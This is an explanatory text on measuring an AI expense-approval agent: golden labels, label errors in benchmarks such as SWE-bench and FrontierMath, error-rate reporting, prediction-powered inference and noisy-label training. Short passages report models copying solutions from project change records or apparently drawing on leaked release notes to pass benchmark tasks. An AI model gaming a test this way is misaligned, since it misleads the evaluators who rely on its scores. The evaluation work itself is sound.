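The gold standard from the spam experiments described earlier is a good test of these ideas, because volunteers later relabelled most of it. Cormack and Lynam built it for the 2005 TREC competition. They started with about 43,000 emails from Enron, of which only about 2,400 turned out to be spam, and added some 50,000 spam messages from another collection, altered to look as if Enron's staff had received them.

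Reading all the Enron mail would have been slow, and tired people make mistakes, so a spam filter gave each message a first label. Cormack and Lynam then ran four filters over the collection, and a person judged the messages where a filter disagreed with the current label. They ran the filters again with the corrected labels, which produced new disagreements, and repeated the process until a round changed no labels.

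It changed 733 labels in the end, 601 of them from wanted mail to spam. But the counts for the separate rounds add up to 939 changes, so people reversed an earlier correction about 100 times. Messages about sports betting pools, stock tips and religion were particularly hard to label. People first called many of them spam, then decided that the recipients had probably signed up for them. These cases were contestable, and harder to settle because nobody could ask the recipients.

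This procedure broke two of the rules given above. The people judging the messages could see each filter's verdict and the current label while they worked, which may have influenced their judgments. Also, if every filter agreed with a wrong label, nobody looked at the message. Lynam acknowledges the second problem but thinks it is rare, because good filters tend to make different mistakes.

The SpamOrHam website tested this by showing volunteers messages from the whole collection, whether or not the filters had disagreed about them. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) gives early results for 81,013 messages. The volunteers' votes matched the gold standard on about 92% of them. On 1,618 messages, several people had voted and their overall vote disagreed with the gold standard. Some of these were errors in the gold standard, such as a message to an alumni mailing list that was wrongly labelled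 as spam. In others the volunteers were wrong, as when they took a legitimate airline advertisement for spam, or when many of them fell for a fraudulent message that claimed to be from PayPal.

Cormack and Kołcz later compared two volunteers' labels for each of 80,476 messages. The volunteers disagreed with each other on 10% of messages, a kappa of 0.79. Each volunteer disagreed with the gold standard on only 6.9%. One would expect this lower rate if the gold standard was more accurate than the volunteers, because a mistake by either volunteer can make them disagree with each other, while disagreements with a more accurate set of labels usually come from one volunteer's mistakes.

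The second volunteer can also act as a tie-breaker. The first volunteer disagreed with the gold standard on 5,535 messages, and the second agreed with the gold standard on 4,068 of them (73%). This is decent evidence for the gold standard, even though each volunteer was less accurate than the labels they were checking.

That leaves 1,467 messages, or 1.8%, on which both volunteers rejected the gold label. Chance can't explain most of these. Cormack and Kołcz estimate that each volunteer made random errors on about 5% of messages, so both would err on the same message only about 0.3% of the time, or on roughly 200 messages. Something about the rest must have led both volunteers to the same answer. Some will be errors in the gold standard, and some will be convincing frauds like the PayPal message. Others probably arose because the volunteers defined spam differently, since they labelled 59.6%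 of the messages as spam, compared with 57.5% in the gold standard. Adding volunteers wouldn't show which explanation applies to which message. Someone who knows the definition has to read the messages, and for an expense policy that person is Priya.

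## Scoring a system and checking the golden dataset

Suppose Priya's company now has a golden dataset of 1,000 randomly chosen claims, 50 of which are labeled as claims to refuse. A program that approves every claim without reading it gets the other 950 right, so its accuracy is 95%.

Developers can avoid being misled by a high score by scoring a useless program alongside the real one. τ-bench is a test in which AI agents handle customers' requests under the rules of an airline or a shop. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, because the correct outcome in those tasks leaves the database unchanged. An agent that scores 45% on the airline tasks is therefore only 7 percentage points ahead of one that does nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent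 Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure slightly lower, at 5 of 115 tasks.

When most items are valid, a system that accepts everything can score higher on accuracy than one that catches mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty school programs. Human experts had checked part of this feedback and found about 7.5% of it invalid. The LLM judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy would be about 82%.

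### Four figures to report

A developer should report four figures. The *false approval rate* is the share of bad claims that the system approves, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of good claims that it refuses. The third figure is the share of all claims that it refers to a person. The fourth is the *approval gap*, which is the system's approval rate minus the approval rate in the golden labels.

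Here are two invented versions of an expense agent, scored on the 1,000 claims. A referral doesn't count as a correct decision, because every golden label in this example is either "approve" or "refuse".

| | Version A | Version B | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 good claims: approved / refused / referred | 890 / 10 / 50 | 925 / 5 / 20 | 950 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 bad claims: approved / refused / referred | 5 / 30 / 15 | 20 / 25 / 5 | 50 / 0 / 0 |
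| Accuracy | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| False approval rate | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| False refusal rate | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Referred | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Approval gap | −5.5 points | −0.5 points | +5 points |

Version B is more accurate than version A but approves four times as many bad claims. The difference in false approvals is unlikely to be luck, even with only 50 bad claims, because the 95% intervals for the two rates (4% to 21% for A and 28% to 54% for B) don't overlap.

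Version B's approval gap is almost zero because the 20 bad claims it approves nearly cancel out the 25 good claims it doesn't approve. The gap shows whether the system approves too many claims overall, but it can approve the right number and still choose the wrong ones.

The same thing happened with an LLM that marked answers to questions about videos. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) compared its marks on 200 answers with a human standard, which consisted of two people's marks, with another LLM settling their disagreements. When three of the four examples in the marker's prompt were acceptances, it accepted 86% of the answers, 29.5 points more than the human standard. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When only one of the four examples was an acceptance, its acceptance rate was just 1.5 points above the human standard, but it still wrongly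 rejected 30 answers and wrongly accepted 33, which was 38% of the 87 it should have rejected.

The experiment also provides some evidence that including approvals among a prompt's examples can make an LLM lenient. This evidence is limited because the lenient prompt's examples also had a different mix of question types.

Any claims with the golden label "needs review" need their own row in the table, because approving one is a less serious mistake than approving a forged receipt.

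### Weighting the errors by cost

To choose between the two versions, Priya has to say how much each mistake costs. Suppose a false approval costs $40, the size of Maya's original overspend. A false refusal costs $20 in time spent on the complaint and the resubmission, and a referral costs $3 of a manager's time. The totals are then

A: 5 × $40 + 10 × $20 + 65 × $3 = $595

B: 20 × $40 + 5 × $20 + 25 × $3 = $975

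Version A is cheaper, although it is less accurate. Version B would be cheaper only if a false approval cost less than about $15.

This calculation makes version A look better than it is, because it counts every referral as a problem solved. In the earlier examples, managers approved 60% of the bad claims referred to them. At that rate, they would approve 9 of the 15 bad claims that A refers and 3 of the 5 that B refers. Adding $40 for each brings A's total to $955 and B's to $1,095. A is still ahead, but by much less, and its lead depends partly on how lenient the managers are.

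A flat $40 is crude too, because one forged hotel bill for $4,000 costs as much as a hundred dinners like Maya's. It's better to add up the actual amounts where the claims show them. If the dataset contains extra borderline claims, the developer first has to weight the counts to match the real mix of claims.

Some harms are hard to put in dollars, such as employees learning that overspending gets approved. Priya could instead set a limit, for example a false approval rate of at most 10%, and choose the cheapest version that meets it.

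### What "99%+ accuracy" would have to state

Ramp's help page says early customers reduced manual reviews by about 85% "while maintaining 99%+ accuracy". Ramp's launch announcement says its agents enforce policy with 99% accuracy and escalate only 10–15% of expenses. A trade-press summary, TechIntelPro's *Ramp Introduces AI Agents for Finance Automation* (2025), says early users reported 99% accuracy "in approvals". These accuracy figures may or may not come from the same measurement.

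Read literally, the last version means that 99% of the agent's approvals are correct. An agent that approves 850 of 1,000 expenses would then wrongly approve eight or nine. If 50 of the 1,000 broke the policy, its false approval rate is about 17%. If only 10 broke the policy, a program that approved everything would also have 99% accuracy.

The 99% could be the rate of agreement with reviewers that Ramp tracks on its dashboard, but Ramp doesn't say so. Lenient reviewers would raise that rate. Ramp also doesn't say on the help page who decided the correct answers, how the expenses were chosen, whether referred expenses count, or how many of the expenses broke the policy.

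A vendor could supply all this in one sentence, such as "We took 2,000 random expenses from March, and two reviewers labelled them without seeing the agent's answers; the agent wrongly approved 12 of the 100 that broke the policy, wrongly refused 9 of the other 1,900, and referred 240." This invented agent would be wrong on about 1% of the expenses, but a customer could see that it approves 12% of violations.

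### Errors in trusted test sets

All these figures are reliable only if the golden labels are right. In 2026, audits found serious errors in three well-known tests of AI models, even though experts had written or checked much of the material.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which are small programs that check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138. For example, one problem's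 tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

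Some of these tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, which is the programming equivalent of a false approval. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

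Labelling a dinner against a $75 limit is easier than writing research mathematics, so an expense dataset may well have fewer errors. But specialists made these sets, and two of the three had an elaborate review process. A company with two labellers and a written guide should expect some of its labels to be wrong.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

If 3% of the approve-or-refuse labels in a golden dataset are wrong, a perfect system scores 97%. Wrong user actions lower its score in the same way.

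About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If none of them can be solved, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models may have seemed to improve slowly partly because little room was left.

Models can score above such a limit if the answers have leaked to them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and a rough estimate of which software version had introduced it. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had information from the software's release notes. A score higher than the labels should allow is therefore a reason to check for leaked answers.

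Wrong labels can also make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose 60 of 1,000 claims break the policy, but the labellers missed ten small overspends and marked them "approve". A perfect system refuses all 60, so it scores 99% and appears to have made ten false refusals. A system that wrongly approves those ten but gets the rest right scores 100%. Ten wrong labels might not matter with weaker systems, but they can decide which system the company uses once the candidates are within a percentage point of each other.

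In the best-known study of this problem, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to pick out suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had crowdworkers check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets. When they rescored 34 image models on a corrected version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the overall ranking hardly changed. But when they ranked the models on only the photographs whose labels they had corrected, the model that did best on the old labels fell to 29th and the worst rose to first.

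That reversal is partly inevitable, because a model that matches the old label on one of these photographs must be wrong by the new one. It can still change which model scores higher on noisier data. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if such photographs made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%. One explanation they offer is that larger models learn consistent labeling mistakes more thoroughly.

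Similar distortions arise when an LLM does the marking, for example by judging whether an expense agent's explanation fits the policy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A system that is right half the time would score 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time would score only 84%. If the judge accepted every answer, both systems would score 100%.

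### Rechecking only the disagreements

When a system disagrees with a golden label, either could be wrong. Rechecking these disagreements finds real errors, but the score becomes less trustworthy if the developer rechecks only those cases.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 golden labels are wrong, and the system shares 30 of the mistakes.

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System agrees with the label** | 890 | 30 |
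| **System disagrees with the label** | 60 | 20 |

Suppose a system agrees with 920 of the 1,000 labels in a golden dataset, so it scores 92%. Reviewers recheck only the 80 disagreements and correct 20 labels in the system's favor, which raises the score to 94%. But 30 of the 920 labels the system agreed with are also wrong, so it is actually right on 890 plus the 20 corrected items, or 91%. The recheck improves the labels but moves the score from one point too high to three points too high, because it misses the errors that the system and the labels share.

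Rechecking in this way can raise the score but can't lower it, because every label that changes belongs to a case already counted as a miss. The 30 shared mistakes still count as successes. If the system and the labellers are both lenient about small overspends, those mistakes stay hidden. Rechecking only the new version's disagreements also gives that version an unfair advantage over the old one.

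Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate new diagnostic tests. They compare a new test with an established one and sometimes run a third test on the samples where the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this approach is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers didn't count those 55 as successes or change any other result, partly because they had retested only the disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports its follow-up tests but doesn't use them to recalculate the new test's performance.

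OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided too, since it covered only problems that o3 often failed. That was reasonable for finding out why models were failing, but it would have missed a lenient test that o3's wrong fixes always passed. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for lenient tests, but people reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That figure leaves out lenient tests, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%.

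Auditing a random sample of the agreements as well fixes this. In the example above, reviewers might check one in five of the 920 agreements, or 184 claims, and find 6 wrong labels. That suggests about 30 wrong labels among all the agreements, and a true accuracy of about 91%. As in the original labelling, the reviewers should get all the claims shuffled together, without the system's answers.

Northcutt and colleagues did something similar with ImageNet. Experts reviewed 1,000 random photographs that the software had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of the labels. Since 89% of all the photographs were unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 6% to about 20%. Most of the additional problems were mild. In 9.1% of the unflagged photographs, the label was right but another label fitted too, and only 3.2% clearly should have had a different label.

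### Keeping the labels up to date

A label that was right last year can be wrong now. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* warns that a meal allowance from 2024 is too restrictive in 2026. Ramp's own limit is 10% above the General Services Administration's rate (the US agency that sets federal travel allowances), and the limit adjusts automatically by city. Whether a $90 dinner is within the limit could therefore depend on the city.

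Each golden case therefore needs the date, the place and the version of the policy that the labellers used. If the developer stores the old policy text with the claim and gives both to the agent, the old label stays correct, and the case still tests whether the agent can apply the rules it is given. To test the agent under the current policy, somebody has to relabel the affected cases. If Priya raises the dinner limit from $75 to $80, the affected cases are the dinners between those amounts and any others whose labels depended on a judgement about the old limit.

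The mix of claims changes as well. Suppose an agent approves 40% of small overspends and 5% of large ones. If small overspends make up 20% of violations, its false approval rate is 12%. If their share grows to 60%, the rate rises to 26%, although the agent hasn't changed. A developer can catch this by labelling a fresh random sample every few months and updating the weights.

Whenever the dataset changes, old and new scores stop being comparable. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines an update that changed the marking criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a relative of τ-bench. Applying the new criteria to 800 saved results changed 77 of them, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and reversed the order of two models. Someone who compared one model's old score with the other's new score could have drawn the wrong conclusion about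 both.

The scoring program can fail too. On the same benchmark, Liu found that rescoring four files of telephone-company tasks cut their scores by 59 to 82 points. The program had failed to recognise the type of agent and had rebuilt the test without some of its tools, but it still printed a score for each file. On another leaderboard, the scoring program recorded about half of one agent's attempts as failures without grading them.

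Liu recommends using a fixed version of the scoring program, reporting what share of attempts it graded, and publishing a list of results that change between versions. When Epoch updated FrontierMath, it published the date and the number of problems it corrected and removed, and it kept the old version available. An expense team can do the same by numbering its datasets and running both the old and the new agent on the latest one. It shouldn't quietly replace a label during a comparison.

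### Tuning to the test

Repeated use can also make a dataset less reliable, even if every label stays correct. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts and tests them on the same 200 bad claims, and each prompt would wrongly approve 15% of bad claims in the long run. Some will do better than others by luck. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best would be expected to wrongly approve about 10% of the claims in the test. In practice, one developer's prompts tend to make similar mistakes, so the false improvement would usually be smaller. But the developer will also read the failures and write instructions to fix them, some of which will help only with those claims.

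The usual protection is for the developer to set aside a random portion of the golden cases, perhaps a third, before any tuning. People can use the rest to compare prompts, study mistakes and choose examples for the agent, but they don't look at the held-back cases until a version is ready for release. If that version wrongly approves 10% of the bad claims used for tuning and 16% of the held-back ones, 16% is the better estimate of its error rate on new bad claims. If there are few cases, some of the gap may be due to chance.

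Near-duplicates should stay in the same portion of the dataset. If Maya takes the same client to the same restaurant every month, and half of those dinners are in the held-back portion, the agent has in effect already seen them. Splitting the data by employee would prevent this, though it makes the two portions harder to match.

SWE-bench Pro has a similar design, with 731 public tasks, 858 held-out ones and 276 private ones, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. Secrecy matters more for a public benchmark, because models can learn the answers from the internet or look them up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A private set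 of expense claims is less exposed, but a colleague could still paste held-back claims into the prompt as examples.

Each use of the held-back portion makes it a little less reliable. A developer who scores the agent on it, changes the prompt and scores the agent again is tuning to it, even without reading the claims. After several releases, the team can move the old held-back cases into the part used for tuning and label new ones to replace them. The fresh random samples that track the changing mix of claims can also serve as replacements, as long as nobody has used them to adjust the agent.

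## Using user feedback together with golden labels

Suppose the expense agent approved 10,000 claims by itself last quarter, and managers later reversed 100 of those approvals. If those 100 were wrong and the rest were right, the agent's error rate is 1%. Priya doubts that managers reversed every wrong approval, because reversing one means taking money back from a colleague. She asks reviewers to audit another 400 automatic approvals, picked at random, and they find 20 (5%) were wrong. Managers had reversed 4 of those 20 and none of the other 380.

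The reversals cover every claim but miss most mistakes, while the audit is more accurate but small. A developer can combine them to better estimate the error rate. Golden labels can also help correct a model's training, and user feedback can help the developer decide which cases reviewers should see next.

### Correcting an estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. It starts from the average prediction, uses the careful measurements to find out how far off the predictions are on average, and subtracts that error. In Priya's case, the reversals take the place of the predictions:

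estimated error rate = share reversed in the log − average of (reversed − wrong) in the audit

"Reversed" and "wrong" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The difference, "reversed" minus "wrong", is 0 for the 384 audited approvals on which managers and reviewers agree, and −1 for the 16 mistakes that managers missed. The average difference is −16/400, or −4%, so the estimate is 1% + 4% = 5%.

The audit alone also gives 5%, because managers had reversed the same share of claims in the audit as in the log. The two estimates differ when those shares differ by chance. Suppose reviewers had found 24 mistakes, of which managers had reversed 8. The audit alone would give 6%. But managers reversed 2% of the audited approvals and only 1% of those in the log, so the audit probably included too many of the mistakes that managers catch. The corrected estimate adds the 1% from the log to the 4% of audited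 approvals (16/400) that were mistakes managers hadn't reversed, which still gives 5%.

This makes the corrected estimate a little steadier. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to the next. For the audit alone it is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.09 percentage points

For the corrected estimate it is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 400 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) = 0.98 percentage points

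The first term comes from the 4% of audited approvals that were wrong and that managers missed. The second comes from the log and is tiny because the log is large. The 95% interval shrinks from 2.9%–7.1% to 3.1%–6.9%.

Priya could have got the same improvement by auditing about 490 claims instead of 400, so feedback on 10,000 claims saved her about 90 golden labels. It saved so few because managers caught only a fifth of the mistakes. If they had caught 16 of the 20 mistakes and reversed 4% of the approvals in the log, the standard error would have been 0.53 points, about the same as from auditing 1,660 claims without feedback.

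A developer can predict this saving before paying for an audit. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of golden labels that would be equally informative without the feedback:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of golden labels, N is the total number of cases, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the feedback and the golden labels. In Priya's case ρ² is 0.19, and it would be 0.79 if managers caught 16 of 20 mistakes. Arawjo concludes from simulations that labels from an LLM grader are worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. But somebody has to set up and run an LLM grader, whereas managers' reversals are already in the log. Priya may as well use them, but they don't justify making the audit much smaller.

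Poor feedback can even make the estimate worse. If managers reversed 10% of approvals without regard to whether they were wrong, the standard error would rise to 1.88 points. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the feedback a weight, λ:

estimated error rate = share wrong in the audit + λ × (share reversed in the log − share reversed in the audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the feedback. The developer chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. That λ is about 0.9 for Priya's managers and 0 for managers who reverse approvals at random.

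#### What the audit has to be like

The method works whatever pattern managers' mistakes follow. Managers can be lenient about small overspends and strict about large ones, because the audit measures their average error directly. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compares the method with an older one and finds that the newer method's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while the older method's do so only under very strong assumptions.

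However, the audited claims have to be a random sample. If Priya's reviewers had checked only the 100 approvals that managers reversed, they might have found that the managers were right every time. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would stay at 1%. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on these corrections assumes that nobody chooses cases in response to earlier feedback, although some extensions drop this assumption.

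Priya should also count only the reversals that managers made before the audit. If reviewers tell managers about the 20 mistakes and managers then reverse all 20, the feedback will look perfect on the audited claims but still be poor on the rest. If the reviewers are as lenient as the managers, the method's estimate will be precise but inaccurate.

#### When an LLM gives the feedback

Most recent uses of these corrections replace the managers with an LLM judge. The judge grades thousands of answers, people grade a small random sample of them, and the developer uses the people's grades to correct the judge's average. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this method to rankings and tests it on a public benchmark and in a company's A/B test.

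*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the 2025 paper that considered a lenient judge, instead corrects for the judge's errors by estimating its two error rates and putting them into the earlier formula for the share of claims that deserve approval. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large samples, this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

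They also tried both methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For each of three pairs of chatbots, they had between 414 and 494 votes, used a random 10% as golden labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and calculated 90% intervals for how often people preferred the first chatbot. On one pair, the intervals based on uncorrected judgements never contained the true figure, whichever model was the judge. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The error-rate formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrow down a figure that must lie between 0% and 100%.

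The judges in this test weren't much help even after correction. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply a ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.22. By Arawjo's formula, using the best judge helped as much as collecting about a quarter more human votes, and using the worst helped almost not at all.

Correction matters more when a developer compares two versions of a system. Arawjo gives the example of a student building a program that comments on practice job interviews. The student writes a version with a plainer, shorter style, and an LLM judge grades 60 outputs from each version out of 25. The plain version scores 0.08 points lower, so the change in style seems to have made no difference. The student then grades a random 15 outputs from each version and uses those grades to correct the judge's scores. This puts the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32,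 because the judge had scored longer outputs too highly. Many developers would have missed this bias, since the judge's grades agreed closely with the student's (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and they would have stopped checking there. Arawjo simulated the scores and built in both the judge's bias and a true gain of 1.5 points, so the example shows how the method works but isn't evidence that such biases are common.

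The feedback's error rates need to be measured again for each new version, because users may catch its mistakes more or less often than the old version's. Suppose Priya knows that managers catch one in five of the current agent's mistakes, and they reverse only 0.5% of a new agent's approvals. If they still catch one in five, the new agent's error rate is 2.5%, half the current agent's 5%. But if its mistakes are nearly all small overspends, and managers catch only one in 20 of those, its error rate is about 10%, and Priya would double her errors by switching to it.

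*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this with real data. Two LLMs answered biology questions from a standard test, and other LLMs judged the answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding the share of right answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong model with high confidence. Collecting some golden labels for each version fixes this but gives up part of the saving.

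### Correcting the training

Priya now estimates that about 500 of the 10,000 approvals were wrong. Managers reversed 100 of them, but the calculation doesn't show which approvals make up the other 400. A developer training a model on managers' decisions therefore can't fix each wrong label, but can adjust for how often the labels are wrong.

In the earlier training example, managers wrongly approve a fraction r = 40% of bad claims and wrongly refuse a fraction s = 2% of good ones. The developer estimates these rates by comparing managers' decisions with the golden labels. If the golden dataset contains 50 bad claims and managers approved 20 of them, the estimate of r is 40%.

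The simplest adjustment is to train the model on the log as it stands and move its cut-off, so that it again approves only claims with more than a 50% chance of being in policy. A claim with exactly that chance has a recorded approval with probability

r + (1 − r − s) / 2

which is 0.4 + 0.58/2, or 69%. The model should therefore approve only when it predicts more than a 69% chance of a recorded approval.

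Natarajan and colleagues' *Learning with Noisy Labels*, from 2013, adjusts the training itself. A model learns by reducing its *loss*, a penalty for wrong answers. Let A be the loss on a claim if the right answer is "approve", and R the loss if the right answer is "refuse". Ordinary training uses A when the log says "approve" and R when it says "refuse". The corrected version uses a mixture:

- for a recorded approval: ((1 − r) × A − s × R) / (1 − r − s)
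- for a recorded refusal: ((1 − s) × R − r × A) / (1 − r − s)

The developer increases the weight of the recorded answer, subtracts some of the loss for the opposite answer, and divides by a number that shrinks as the labels get worse. The corrected loss can be wrong for any single claim, but averaged over many claims, it equals the loss that correct labels would have given.

For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At r = 40% and s = 2%, a model that approves a claim gets a loss of 1.69 if the log records a refusal and −0.03 if it records an approval. A model that refuses a claim gets a loss of 1.03 if the log records an approval and −0.69 if it records a refusal. The negative losses cancel out the effect of managers' mistakes elsewhere in the log.

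In the earlier example, 100 dinners look the same to the model, 30 are in policy, and the log contains about 57 approvals and 43 refusals.

| | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 100 | 43 | 70 | 70 |
| Refuse all 100 | 57 | 30 | 30 |

The model learns to approve all the dinners under ordinary training but to refuse them under the corrected loss. The developer doesn't have to know which of the 57 approvals were mistakes to use the corrected loss.

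The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. With 20 wrong approvals out of 50, the 95% interval for r is 28% to 54%, so the right cut-off could be anywhere from about 63% to 76%. The loss also becomes unstable when managers are very lenient. At r = 90%, the divisor is 0.08 and each recorded refusal counts about 12 times, so a few managers who tapped the wrong button could greatly affect what the model learns. Fiedler's measure of a judge's quality equals this divisor, so corrected estimates also become unstable when that measure is small.

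#### When the errors depend on the case

Both adjustments assume that managers are equally lenient about every bad claim. In the earlier example, they approve 70% of small overspends and 10% of large ones. The overall r is still 40%, so the developer still sets the cut-off at 69%.

The 70% for small overspends is just above that, so the model still approves all of them. The adjustment is too strong for large overspends. A claim that could be a large overspend but has a 60% chance of being in policy has about a 63% chance of a recorded approval. The model should approve this claim but refuses it. With separate error rates, the cut-offs would have been 84% for possible small overspends and 54% for possible large ones.

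The developer can estimate a separate r for each group, but this requires many golden labels. If managers approved 18 of 25 small overspends in the golden dataset, the 95% interval for that group runs from 52% to 86%. Splitting the 25 by seniority or department would leave a handful in each group. The developer also has to think of the right groups, and may not suspect, for example, that managers are more lenient on the last afternoon of the month.

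Chen and colleagues leave errors that vary from case to case for future work. They sketch an estimator that would use each case's details along with the cheap label, but it would correct an average and wouldn't by itself train a model. For now, a developer who corrects the training should compare the corrected and uncorrected models on held-back golden cases, separately for small and large overspends. If the corrected model still approves most of the small overspends, r isn't constant, and the developer can enforce the dollar limit with a fixed rule instead.

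### Using feedback to choose cases for review

A developer can also use feedback to choose which cases to review, rather than as a label. When Tom reverses one of the agent's approvals, the software sends the claim to reviewers, who decide the golden label themselves. If Tom was wrong, the reviewers lose a few minutes, but his mistake doesn't enter the training data.

Reviewing the approvals that managers reversed is an efficient way to find the agent's errors. Managers had reversed four of the approvals in Priya's audit, and all four were wrong. Four cases are a small sample, but even at the bottom of the 95% interval, about half of the reversed approvals would be wrong, compared with 5% of all approvals. Reviewing the 100 reversals in the log should therefore turn up at least 50 errors, while reviewing 100 random approvals would turn up about five.

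But reviewers who see only the reversals will miss the roughly 400 mistakes that managers let through. They also need a random sample of the other cases, as they do when they recheck golden labels. If they check all 100 reversals and a random 400 of the other 9,900 approvals, they can estimate the error rate, as long as they weight the two groups by their true sizes.

People disagree about whether developers should go further and let a model learn from what users say. The best evidence comes from chatbots, where people often give feedback without meaning to, for example by writing "that's wrong" or repeating a question.

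#### Evidence that feedback is a poor teacher

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. People in LMSYS were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, while those in WildChat were mostly using one for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations and found that more than half of them contained feedback, mostly negative.

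Praise was a doubtful sign of quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. A chatbot that learned from this praise would refuse improper requests less often.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, first by making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. On WildBench, a test of hard requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral's score hardly changed with LMSYS feedback and rose with WildChat feedback.

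Another experiment used the content of the users' complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the small ones being trained, rewrote the criticised answers either from scratch or with the user's complaint as input. The small models were then trained on the rewritten answers, and GPT-4 graded the results.

| Model and source of feedback | MT-Bench: from scratch / with complaint | WildBench: from scratch / with complaint |
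|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
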